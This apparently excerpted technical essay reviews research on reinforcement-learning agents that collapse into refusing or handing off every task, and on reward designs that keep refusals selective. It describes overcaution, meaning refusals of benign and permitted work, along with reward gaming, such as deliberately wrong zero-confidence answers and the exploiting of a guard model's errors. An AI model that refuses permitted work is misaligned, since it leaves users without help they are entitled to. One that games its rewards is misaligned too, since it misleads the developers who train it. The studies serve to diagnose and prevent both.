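The delay did most to protect accuracy. The last row also fits the threshold. With a constant reward of 0.5 for not answering and no penalty for errors, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and the GRPO version of this model averaged 45% accuracy. The agent answered less than half the questions and got 62% of those right. That is too cautious for a useful search agent, but it is roughly what the reward encouraged, and the agent still chose which questions to answer.

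### How a reward of 0.05 stopped an agent from answering

Zhang and colleagues produced a far more complete collapse with a reward one-tenth the size. They gave refusals a fixed reward, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. As before, some runs started from the ordinary model and others from a model trained on demonstrations. Dashes mark combinations with no reported result:

| Reward for refusing | Refusals, no demonstrations | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Refusals, after demonstrations | Accuracy, after demonstrations |
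|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.80 | – | – | 44.1% | 42.6% |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, answering earns more on average whenever the model has more than a 5% chance of being correct. The same model learned to answer 49% of questions correctly when refusals earned nothing, and Zhang and colleagues had also removed the training questions it always failed in a trial run. The agent therefore gave up much of the available reward by refusing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusals partly to effort, since refusing takes a few words and answering takes several searches.

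Dividing by the standard deviation probably contributed too, as it did with the lookup bonus. Yang and colleagues work out the effect of a penalty for wrong answers in a group with no correct answer. If k of G rollouts abstain and the rest are wrong, the advantages are the same for any size of penalty:

- abstaining: +√((G − k) / k)
- answering wrongly: −√(k / (G − k))

The same algebra applies to a reward for refusing. In the groups of 16 that Zhang and colleagues used, a single refusal alongside 15 wrong answers gets an advantage of +3.87, whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5.

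The division also raises the success rate an attempt needs before training stops favouring abstention, and this threshold rises further as more rollouts abstain. With a penalty of 0.1 and no reward for abstaining, the threshold under Chow's rule is 9%. After the division, it is about 25% if one of eight rollouts abstains. If seven abstain, it is 50%, because the one attempt gets +2.65 for a success and −2.65 for a failure. When Yang and colleagues trained with this penalty and the usual division, the agent abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

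With a large penalty, the same calculation can make an agent act too readily. If λ is 4 and only one of eight rollouts acts, the division lowers the threshold from 80% to 50%. A developer who sets λ to reflect how harmful an error really is may therefore not get the intended trade-off. Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group's mean without dividing, which keeps the intended threshold.

Yang and colleagues removed the division from their own method, EchoSpec. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of careful searching, then trained it with a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers and a reward of 1 for abstaining when the evidence was missing. On seven sets of ordinary questions, the 7-billion-parameter agent had 47.1% precision and 34.9% accuracy, compared with 37.2% and 36.5% for training on exact matches. It abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence, but also on 27.8% of those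 with the evidence intact. The method avoided both kinds of collapse, but the agent still couldn't reliably tell when to abstain.

### A different refusal reward for each question

Zhang and colleagues' own solution, AWA-RL, sets the reward for refusing according to how hard each question is for the model. They measure the success rate p of a version trained without abstention, treating anything below 5% as 5%, and set the reward at:

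h = 1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, controls how willing the agent should be to try. With γ = 1, refusing gets a higher reward than answering on any question with a success rate below 50%. With γ = 0.2, this threshold falls to about 25%, and refusing a question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time gets a reward of only about 0.04.

A correction then adjusts the reward for refusing across the whole batch. The reward rises if the agent refuses less often than the measured success rates would justify and falls if it refuses more often, approaching −1 when nearly every rollout ends in a refusal. The lower reward gives the agent an incentive to start answering again before it collapses to always refusing.

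With γ = 0.2, the results were much better than with a fixed reward:

| Starting point | Refusals | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 24.6% | 45.9% | 59.1% |
| After demonstrations | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

After demonstrations, a fixed reward of 0.2 gave lower accuracy (48.8%) and slightly lower precision (64.9%). The choice of γ still matters, because accuracy was only 32.2% with γ = 1 and no demonstrations.

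The benefit may not carry over to other settings. When Yang and colleagues tested the published AWA-RL model, it never explicitly refused a question whose evidence had been deleted, and it refused at most about 1% of ordinary questions. They allowed four searches, whereas Zhang and colleagues had allowed up to 20 turns, and in 60% of the deleted-evidence attempts the agent reached the limit and asked for a fifth search. The limit may explain many of the missing refusals, but it also means the agent's caution depended on being able to finish searching.

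### Why the same could happen with hand-offs

The collapses above all involve agents that stop answering or stop attempting a proof. No published reinforcement learning run appears to show an agent collapsing to handing every task to a human. One could still happen, because a hand-off, like a refusal, ends the task for a reward that doesn't depend on the agent's skill. For this reason, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the two as one action with a fixed reward, which the developer adjusts to control how often the agent takes it.

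The closest published case is *xRouter* (2025), which trained a model to decide which of several other models should handle a query. Its developers had hoped for elaborate strategies, such as switching models partway through, but the router settled on picking one model and formatting its reply. They describe this as learning to avoid failure rather than to excel. The router's behaviour narrowed under a similar incentive, but it still got queries answered.

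Other experiments on asking for help have not reported a collapse. *EdgeWise* (2026) trained a small model to pass difficult steps to a larger one in the cloud. Many of the small model's early hand-offs were inappropriate because its demonstrations had mainly taught it the format of a hand-off. Scoring each decision separately then brought its choices closer to those of a critic model. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that could ask a human questions and then continue. A useful question earned 0.3 and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. Part of the final reward also depended on asking relevant questions, to guard against an agent that never asks.

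The risk probably depends on the model as well as the rewards. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident models had to be before they acted on a prediction instead of passing it to a human. The threshold differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and by 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. These models had no special training for the task, so two developers could use the same rewards and start with agents that hand off at very different rates. An agent that starts by handing off most tasks has few attempts to learn from. If it stops attempting tasks altogether, its rollouts all earn the same reward, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses why training then does little to restore the attempts.

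## Why a policy that has stopped acting seldom recovers

An agent that hands off every customer could learn to change bookings again if it tried a change, succeeded and earned the reward. But the more firmly it has settled on handing off, the less often it tries. The KL penalty should pull it back toward its earlier behaviour, but that pull weakens almost as fast as the attempts become rarer. Che, Yuan and colleagues derived this result in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* and tested it on two language models.

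### One factor weakens both forces

They treat the choice between acting and a safe action as a gate. For each task the model computes a number v, and it acts with probability

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

At v = 0 it acts half the time. A large positive v means that it nearly always acts, and a large negative v that it almost never does. If acting earns m on average and the safe action earns 0, the expected reward is σ(v) · m, and its gradient with respect to v is:

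σ′(v) · m, where σ′(v) = σ(v) · (1 − σ(v))

The KL penalty compares this gate with the reference model's gate, v₀. It pushes v back toward v₀ with a force of:

β · σ′(v) · (v₀ − v)

The last term in this formula pulls v back harder the farther it moves away. But σ′(v) multiplies both that term and the reward gradient, and it shrinks much faster than the term grows.

Suppose the airline agent acts for 95% of customers before training, so v₀ is about 2.94, and β is 0.04. Take the customers for whom it succeeds 95% of the time. With a penalty of 4 for a harmful error, acting for them earns 0.75 on average, and both forces push toward acting:

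| Gate v | Chance of acting | σ′(v) | Reward gradient | Pull of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.029 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 0.0050 | 0.0021 |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 0.000034 | 0.000024 |

At v = −10, both forces are more than a thousand times weaker than at v = 0. An entropy bonus doesn't help, because its gradient also has σ′(v) as a factor.

These figures are averages over many rollouts, and most groups give no reward signal. At v = −10 the agent acts about once in 22,000 rollouts, so only about one in 2,750 groups of eight contains an attempt. In the others, every rollout earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Even when the agent acts in one rollout in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight and 77.4% of groups of 256 contain no attempt.

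### What the KL penalty charges for never acting

The KL penalty for complete collapse is also surprisingly small. If an agent went from acting for 95% of customers to acting for none, its divergence from the original policy would be log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, which gives a penalty of 0.12 per customer at β = 0.04. Suppose the agent succeeds with 60% of customers overall, so that acting has an average reward of −1. The original policy then averages −0.95 per customer, while never acting averages −0.12 after the KL penalty. The original policy would score higher only if β were above about 0.32, and the highest value that Modecrua and colleagues tried was 0.2.

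The KL penalty can even favour the safe action. Che and colleagues point out that it applies only to the kind of response the agent gives. If training has changed how the agent handles bookings but not how it words a hand-off, acting adds to the penalty and handing off doesn't.

Reversing the divergence would change this. The usual penalty averages over the trained policy's own outputs, so an action that the policy has abandoned hardly affects it. If the penalty averaged over the reference model's outputs instead, it would grow without limit as acting disappeared. In the example where acting loses 1 on average, with one gate for all customers, this version would leave the agent acting for about 4% of them, compared with about three in ten billion under the usual version. Che and colleagues derive the higher minimum rate of acting mathematically, but their language-model runs all use the usual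 penalty.

### Why the agent also abandons tasks it can do

The gate formula by itself doesn't explain why an agent would stop serving the customers for whom it succeeds 95% of the time. For them the reward gradient always favours acting, even if only slightly. In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse requires three conditions together:

1. Acting on every task loses reward on average.
2. The gates for different tasks depend on shared parameters, through a signal with a limited range.
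3. The safe action is one of the actions that the policy chooses between during training.

Suppose again that half the customers are easy and half are hard, and that the agent succeeds with 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. Acting then earns 0.75 on average for an easy customer and loses 2.75 for a hard one. If each kind of customer had its own gate parameter, training would move that parameter toward v₀ + m/β, which is about 22 for easy customers and −66 for hard ones. The agent would correctly serve all the easy customers and hand off all the hard ones.

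A neural network shares parameters across tasks. In the paper's simplified model, every gate has the form v = b + w · φ, where φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that reflects how promising the task looks. Training on hard customers lowers the shared parameter b more strongly than training on easy ones raises it, so at first the agent acts less for everyone. To serve only the easy half, the agent needs a w large enough to separate the two groups, but by then it is making few attempts to learn from. While the agent is collapsed, w grows at most logarithmically with training time.

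Recovery is possible but can take a very long time. Che and colleagues simulated a policy facing equal numbers of questions with success rates of 90% and 20%, with a penalty of 4.5. When the signal φ separated the two kinds well, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions, but after 10,000 updates abstaining was the trained policy's most likely choice on every question. With a moderately informative signal, the policy began answering again after about 33,000 updates, but with a weak or strong signal it had not done so after ten million. Changing β by a factor of 100 changed the recovery times by less than a factor of two. When they let the signal take any value, the policy recovered by about update 10,000.

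The first condition may be common. On a 2025 leaderboard that tests models on factual questions and subtracts a point for each error, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training the others with the same reward would at first push them toward abstaining. They assume that those models decline a question whenever their confidence is below a sharp threshold, and they don't show that the models would go on to collapse.

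### Rising reward and vanishing coverage

A developer who watches only the average reward will mistake this collapse for improvement. In the airline example, the agent averages −0.95 when it acts for 95% of customers, −0.10 when it acts for 10% and −0.01 when it acts for 1%. The curve climbs toward zero and levels off, much as it would if the agent were learning. An agent that served only the easy half would average 0.375, so a curve that settles just below zero is a reason to check how often the agent still acts.

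The rise in average reward also slows, because each update depends on how often the agent still acts. The remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as much training. The average reward becomes positive only if the agent starts acting mainly on tasks where it usually succeeds.

### What group normalization changes

The calculations so far don't divide advantages by the standard deviation. GRPO does, and this division distorts the collapse as well as small shaping terms and rewards for refusing. While attempts are still fairly common, it speeds up the collapse, and the remaining loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of updates.

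Once groups contain at most one attempt, the division cancels the size of the penalty, as in the earlier example of one attempt among eight rollouts. So the agent learns as if every penalty were 1, and training favours acting whenever the success rate is above 50%.

With a penalty of 4, the agent should hand off all customers for whom it succeeds 60% of the time. If these customers had their own gate parameter, training in groups of eight would discourage acting while attempts were common and encourage it once they were rare. These effects balance when the agent acts for about 23% of these customers. Larger groups lower this percentage, so the group size determines how often the agent takes a risk that the penalty was meant to prevent.

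The distortion can also stop a collapse. The average success rate across the mix of easy and hard airline customers is 60%, so the shared number b would start to rise again once attempts became rare. If the average were below 50%, normalization would keep pushing b down.

Che and colleagues tested these predictions by training only a small gate on top of a frozen language model. When attempts were rare, changing the penalty between 1, 4 and 9 did not change the direction or relative strength of the push, as predicted. Enlarging the groups from 64 to 256 lowered the acting rate below which this held by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

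Discarding groups whose rewards are all equal doesn't reverse the collapse either. Some training systems do this and sample new groups until every group in the batch has differing rewards. If the agent acts in one rollout in a thousand, filling a batch this way takes about 125 times as many rollouts. Each update then moves the gate about 125 times as far, so the movement per rollout is unchanged. The KL penalty applies only once per update, so it is about 125 times weaker per rollout.

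Leaving out groups in which every rollout failed helped Wang's household agents, but only because the prediction bonus had given those groups a harmful gradient. When every rollout in a group hands off for the same reward, the group has no gradient to remove.

### The collapse in two language models

For their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. A correct answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 4.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right was above about 82%. They chose the mixture of questions so that answering all of them would lose reward overall.

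The model's first word had to be one of two markers, one to answer and one to refuse, and refusing ended the attempt. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering from the model's output without sampling. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so that normalization can't have caused what followed.

They then measured the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training:

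| Run | Start | Step 10 | Step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, three runs | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.00002 or less |
| 1.5 billion, hard questions' reward removed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 billion, one run | 0.555 | near 0 | 1.000 |
| 7 billion, hard questions' reward removed | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The smaller model could still answer the easy questions. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. They had it attempt each question 256 times, and in each run they could be confident that the success rate had stayed above the 82% threshold for at least 432 of the 500 questions.

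In three control runs, Che and colleagues set the reward advantages of the hard questions to zero and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty on those questions and the random choices. The smaller model kept answering the easy questions in all three. So in the ordinary runs, failures on hard questions had taught the model to stop answering easy ones. At the end of the ordinary runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero on a fixed set of test questions, and the KL gradient on the gate was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108 at the same step.

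The 7-billion-parameter model abstained more often from the start. When it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. Its probability of answering collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It began answering again between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions in the easy set. The recovery fits the prediction that the collapse is very slow to end but not permanent. With only one run, though, we can't tell whether the larger model recovered because of its size or by chance.

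These experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs. Both models come from the Qwen2.5 family, the task is short question answering, and the researchers built the mixture to make the collapse likely. A single choice between two markers may also be easier to suppress than a decision to hand off after several turns, which an agent can word in many ways. The formal analysis leaves out clipping and doesn't fully cover the kind of model the researchers trained, an ordinary transformer in which the same weights produce both the decision and the answer.

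### Success and failure with the same reward

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed a similar collapse with a milder penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. With 64 examples per batch, abstention quickly reached 100% and the gradient disappeared. With batches of 128 and 256, accuracy also fell early on, but less severely. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B ended up abstaining on 83% of questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 23% to 12%.

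One proposed explanation for how the collapse begins is that most groups with at least one abstention and one answer contained no correct answer. In such a group, abstaining gets a positive advantage as long as it earns more than an error, so most of the evidence at the start of training favours abstaining.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, only correct answers earn a reward on half the questions. On the other half, abstaining earns 1 if no rollout for that question is correct and −1 if any is. The second stage applies this conditional reward to every question. Llama-3.1-8B ended with 42.7% correct answers and 40.6% abstentions, compared with 34.9% and 53.6% under the fixed reward.

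A policy can also get stuck at the other extreme. In one variant, only correct answers were rewarded throughout the first stage, and the model stopped abstaining. The second stage could not bring abstention back because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward. The gate formula predicts this too, since σ′(v) is as small at v = 10 as at v = −10.

*TruthRL* used the same values of 1, 0 and −1 and reports a success. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions with the help of retrieved documents, and different runs varied the reward for abstaining:

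| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With a reward of 0, wrong answers fell by more than half and correct answers increased. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, so it wasn't abstaining at random.

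Che and colleagues give two reasons why this result doesn't contradict theirs, and apply them to *TIAR* as well. First, normalization makes every penalty act like 1, so it changes nothing in these two studies, which already set the penalty at 1. Second, answering every question may not lose reward when the model has retrieved documents. Before training, the model was right in 53% of the attempts where it gave an answer, slightly above the 50% needed to break even, which supports the second reason.

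Results without retrieved documents are harder to explain this way. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was right in only 39% of its attempts on the same benchmark, so answering everything would have lost reward. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. Losing reward on average is therefore necessary for the collapse but evidently not enough to cause it. Perhaps the model learned to tell easy questions from hard ones before it could stop answering altogether, although *TruthRL* doesn't test this. *KARL*'s results suggest that batch size and the choice of training questions also affect the outcome.

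### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

A related collapse can occur in image classifiers that are allowed to abstain. In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019), Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues gave a classifier an extra output that meant "abstain" and penalized its use. They argue that with a fixed penalty and long enough training, the network ends up abstaining either always or never, and their experiments with fixed penalties showed the same tendency. If the penalty is close to zero, the network soon abstains on every image, the gradients vanish and learning stops.

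Changing the abstention penalty during training prevented total abstention. The network first trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) without the option to abstain. The penalty then started low and rose steadily. In one test, 10% of the images had random labels and a visible smudge, and the network learned to abstain on almost exactly those images. With further training, it began to memorize the random labels and abstained less, so the schedule prevented the extreme of always abstaining but not the drift toward never abstaining.

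In *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, Barnes and Barnes (2021) also adjusted the penalty, using a controller to hold abstention at a share the user chooses. On simulated climate data, this improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over an ordinary network that discarded its least confident predictions. AWA-RL's batch-wide correction to the reward for refusing works similarly, but its target refusal rate is based on the model's measured success.

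An agent that hands off a customer doesn't find out whether its booking change would have worked. A classifier, by contrast, can keep learning about images on which it abstains, because its training data include a label for every image, though some labels may be wrong.

Abstaining on everything can also be the best policy. *Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares classification to betting on horses and proves that if a winning bet returns less than the stake, the best strategy is never to bet. In that case the developer has to change the payoffs, because better training would only lead to the same policy.

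### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c, its estimated chance of being right. After training, a separate rule withholds the answer if c is below the payoff threshold λ / (1 + λ). The training score is:

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and α is the weight of a reward for correctness. The rest of the formula is a version of the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right.

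If the model is right with probability q and reports confidence c, the gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c). A model that is right 95% of the time but reports a confidence of 0 gets a gradient of 1.9, so it can recover quickly from extreme caution. The factor σ′(v) no longer appears because the model has no gate.

The scoring rule alone isn't enough, however. Suppose the model reports its confidence accurately:

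| Chance of a correct answer | Expected score, scoring rule only | Expected score with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 2.85 |

With the scoring rule alone, a model that answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time could raise its score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Setting α above 1 removes this incentive, and Che and colleagues used α = 2. They also warn against giving the same score to all confidence reports below the deployment threshold. In a simulation that did this, the gradient in that range disappeared, and the learned confidence settled right at the threshold.

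With this method, the policy answered 44.2% of questions in the simulation where the penalty had led to total abstention, close to the ideal 46.9%. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the language models' question mixture, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In both models, a small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state after it had read the question, so the experiments don't show that a model could learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

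The method also depends on an accurate verdict for each answer. A judge as lenient as the one Im tested would pass the agent much more often than the agent succeeds, and training would teach the agent to predict that inflated pass rate. The threshold would then let through many changes that the airline would want to stop.

The hardest requirement for an agent is to attempt every task during training. A wrong answer to a factual question does no damage, but an airline agent can't practise by cancelling real tickets. A developer could train it on a copy of the database or score a proposed change without carrying it out. Training on a copy helps only to the extent that its customers and tools resemble the real ones. Scoring a proposal can show whether the agent chose the right change, but not how the customer would have responded or whether the agent could have repaired a mistake. The agent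 must also still be able to refuse when the rulebook forbids a request, because refusing is then correct.

Irreversible actions also limit what the threshold can do after training. The agent's chance of success changes as it looks up bookings and talks to the customer, so it needs a new confidence estimate before each action it can't undo. Even if those estimates are accurate, an agent that acts at 95% confidence will be wrong in one case in twenty. If even one error would be unacceptable, a person has to approve the action, however confident the agent is.

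## Training agents to refuse and hand off selectively

BAPO delays the reward for a safe action, and another approach trains reported confidence instead of abstention. Both change what an agent gains by giving up, but neither teaches it which requests to refuse. Training only on harmful requests can't teach this either, because if each refusal earns 1, an agent that refuses everything earns the same full reward as one that recognizes harm.

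### Pairing harmful tasks with benign ones

The usual remedy is to add a benign version of each harmful task. AgentHarm, a benchmark for testing agents, contains such pairs. In one pair, the agent has the same tools for generating an image, turning it into a video and posting it on X. The harmful request is for a fake video of two politicians, presented as real, and the benign one is for a nature video. If the right response to each version earns 1, the average rewards are:

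| Agent | Harmful tasks only | Half harmful, half benign |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always complies | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refuses only harmful tasks | 1 | 1 |

The table assumes that the agent succeeds at every benign task it tries. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, always complying earns 0.15, and training favours refusing until the agent can tell the two versions apart. Raising the share of benign tasks helps, because always complying earns more than always refusing when that share is above 1 / (1 + s), where s is the success rate on benign tasks. With a 30% success rate, the threshold is 77%.

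The two versions also have to look alike, or the agent can learn to refuse anything that sounds risky. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with four versions of each of 1,000 tasks, keeping the tools the same and the steps similar. The two most informative versions are one that looks risky but is authorized and one that looks routine but is unauthorized. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorized actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorized tasks. Qwen3.8-27B blocked 97.4% and completed 37.1%, while an "uncensored" version of it, with refusal training weakened or removed, blocked 66.4% and completed 90.2%. The uncensored version completed more authorized tasks but also blocked fewer unauthorized actions, so making a model refuse less often is not the same as making it more selective.

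### Refusal as a tool

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a training method from Microsoft Research that makes refusal one of the agent's tools. The agent writes a plan, adds a safety check if it chooses to, and then acts or refuses. Calling the refusal tool ends the rollout and records a reason. The researchers used GRPO to train three open-weight models on about 2,000 tasks, some harmful, some benign and some with both a safe and an unsafe solution. They kept AgentHarm's pairs for testing.

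A judge compares every pair of rollouts in a group of four. A rollout gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its score is between 0 and 3. This lets training reward an early refusal more than a late one. For a harmful task, the scores might be:

| What the agent does | Score from comparisons | Score from a pass-or-fail judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 3 | 1 |
| Opens a sensitive page, then refuses | 2 | 0 |
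| Does part of the harmful task | 1 | 0 |
| Does all of it | 0 | 0 |

When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a judge that scored one rollout at a time, the trained Qwen2.5-7B refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%. It also did worse on the benign tasks it attempted. But the replacement judge had only two labels, "appropriate" and "inappropriate", so the advantage of the comparisons may come from finer grading rather than from comparing rollouts.

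The judge's instructions discourage needless refusals. On a benign task, the agent shouldn't refuse even if tool errors prevent it from finishing, and in doubtful cases the judge should prefer the more helpful rollout. A failed attempt at a benign task should therefore rank above a refusal, however unlikely the agent was to succeed. This is reasonable when the only question is whether a request is harmful, but it would be a bad rule for an airline agent that is unsure and should hand off before canceling a ticket it can't restore.

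The judge didn't always apply these instructions as intended. In one logged group, a user asked for a summary of research on sound-wave therapy. The rollout that refused got 2.0 points, while two that answered got 1.0 and 0.5. The six comparisons award six points in total, an average of 1.5 per rollout, so the judge's scores alone would have made this refusal more likely.

### Refusals in both directions

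MOSAIC reduced needless refusals in one model and increased them in another. These are the refusal rates on AgentHarm before and after training:

| Model | Harmful tasks | Benign tasks | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 61 → 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 73 → 66 |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 51 → 69 |

The gap is a rough measure of selectivity, because an agent that refuses everything or nothing has a gap of zero. It widened for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 and narrowed for Qwen3-4B.

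Despite its improvement, Phi-4 did worse on another benchmark, where attackers planted instructions in the user's message. The trained model followed them 28% of the time, up from 19%. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B completed 85% of ordinary tasks, up from 44%, partly because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning. Training can therefore make a model refuse more often on one set of benign tasks and complete more of another.

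Giving a model the refusal tool and the safety check can cause needless refusals, even with no further training. Without them, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of AgentHarm's tasks, harmful or benign. With them, they refused about nine in ten harmful tasks but also 19% and 24% of benign ones, respectively.

### What the format and length terms encourage

The judge supplies only part of MOSAIC's reward:

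reward = judge's score + format score − length penalty

The format score runs from 0 to 2. The length penalty is zero for a turn of up to 400 tokens and (L − 400) / 400 for a longer turn of L tokens, so an 800-token turn has a penalty of 1, which reduces the reward as much as losing one comparison.

Both terms may favour refusing. A refusal can take one short tool call, while changing a booking takes several turns, any of which could contain a formatting error or run too long. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 1,172 tokens per turn on benign tasks, and a turn of that length would lose 1.9 points. After training, it averaged 262. The model could avoid the penalty by refusing or by reasoning more briefly. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to caution under uncertainty. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

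The smaller terms matter most when the judge's scores tie, because dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies even a slight length penalty. A developer could limit this effect by applying the penalty only to successful rollouts, as SAAS does with its penalty for searching.

### Asking the user before acting

Some requests call for neither immediate action nor refusal. If an administrator asks an agent to delete a folder, the request may be legitimate, but a mistake would be permanent. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, add a third choice, which is to ask the user for confirmation. The reward depends on the kind of request:

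| Request | Acts at once | Refuses | Asks, then follows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With equal numbers of each type of case, an agent that always gives the same response earns only a third of the available reward. The simulated user answers yes or no at random, so the agent has to read the answer. If the user always agreed, the agent could learn to ask and then act without checking the reply. Sha and colleagues also added a classifier to check that refusals were real, because some models avoided the forbidden tool-call format but still tried to use the tool.

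On Sha and colleagues' own tests, the trained 7-billion-parameter model handled 99.9% of malicious requests and 97.3% of sensitive ones correctly, up from 0.9% and 0%. DeepSeek generated both the training requests and these tests, so the scores may partly reflect the similarity between the two.

Results on ordinary tool-use tasks are mixed. The last two rows come from BFCL, the multi-tool benchmark that Hao and colleagues also used:

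| Test of ordinary tool use | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues' own | 56.0% → 92.5% | 75.0% → 94.6% |
| BFCL | 95.3% → 91.3% | 95.5% → 67.3% |
| BFCL-Live | 75.2% → 54.7% | 74.8% → 42.2% |

Sha and colleagues conclude that the training preserves usefulness, but the larger model lost 28 to 33 points on the outside benchmarks. These scores count correct tool calls, so the agent could have asked for confirmation too often, refused, or made more mistakes. A developer would need to count each kind of response separately to find the cause.

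### Separate rewards for safety and compliance

A safety score alone can't discourage needless refusals, because a refusal is always safe. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore score safety and compliance separately in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. They trained Qwen3 models to answer single requests and let the models look up safety rules first. A safe response to a harmful request earns 1.5. For a request that only sounds harmful, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers, a safe response earns 0.5 and helping earns another 1.

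The mix of requests matters as much as the rewards. Training used about two harmful requests for every five that only sounded harmful:

| Model's response | Equal mix | Two to five |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Always helps | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With equal numbers, refusing everything would have earned more than helping with everything. The mix that Wang and colleagues chose reverses this.

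The models first learned from demonstrations, which made them much safer but also more likely to refuse benign requests. Reinforcement learning then removed most of the needless refusals:

| Model | Benign refusals: original | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.0% | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.1% | 15.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.9% | 17.0% | 5.8% |

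Meanwhile, the share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from between 66% and 74% in the original models to about 99%.

Two details make it less certain that the improvement will carry over to other settings. Qwen3-Guard both supplied the main rewards and scored the tests, so training may have exploited its errors. Much of the gain also came from one benchmark, a harder subset of the collection that supplied the benign training requests. Qwen3-4B's refusals fell from 47.2% to 6.0% on that benchmark, and from an average of 8.6% to 6.0% on the other four.

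Wang and colleagues also tried to discourage unnecessary rule lookups with a penalty of 0.1 that applied only to benign requests. Within 50 steps, the model stopped looking up rules for those requests altogether. Here too, a small penalty could decide the advantage when the responses were otherwise equally good.

Their alternative gives more weight to whichever choice is rarer in a group. If seven of eight rollouts look up the rules, the eighth gets about 2.6 times the weight of each of the others, before any cap. This reduced lookups by about 10% compared with ordinary GRPO. A similar weighting might help an agent that rarely attempts a task, but it can't help once a group contains no attempts.

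### Showing an agent how to continue safely

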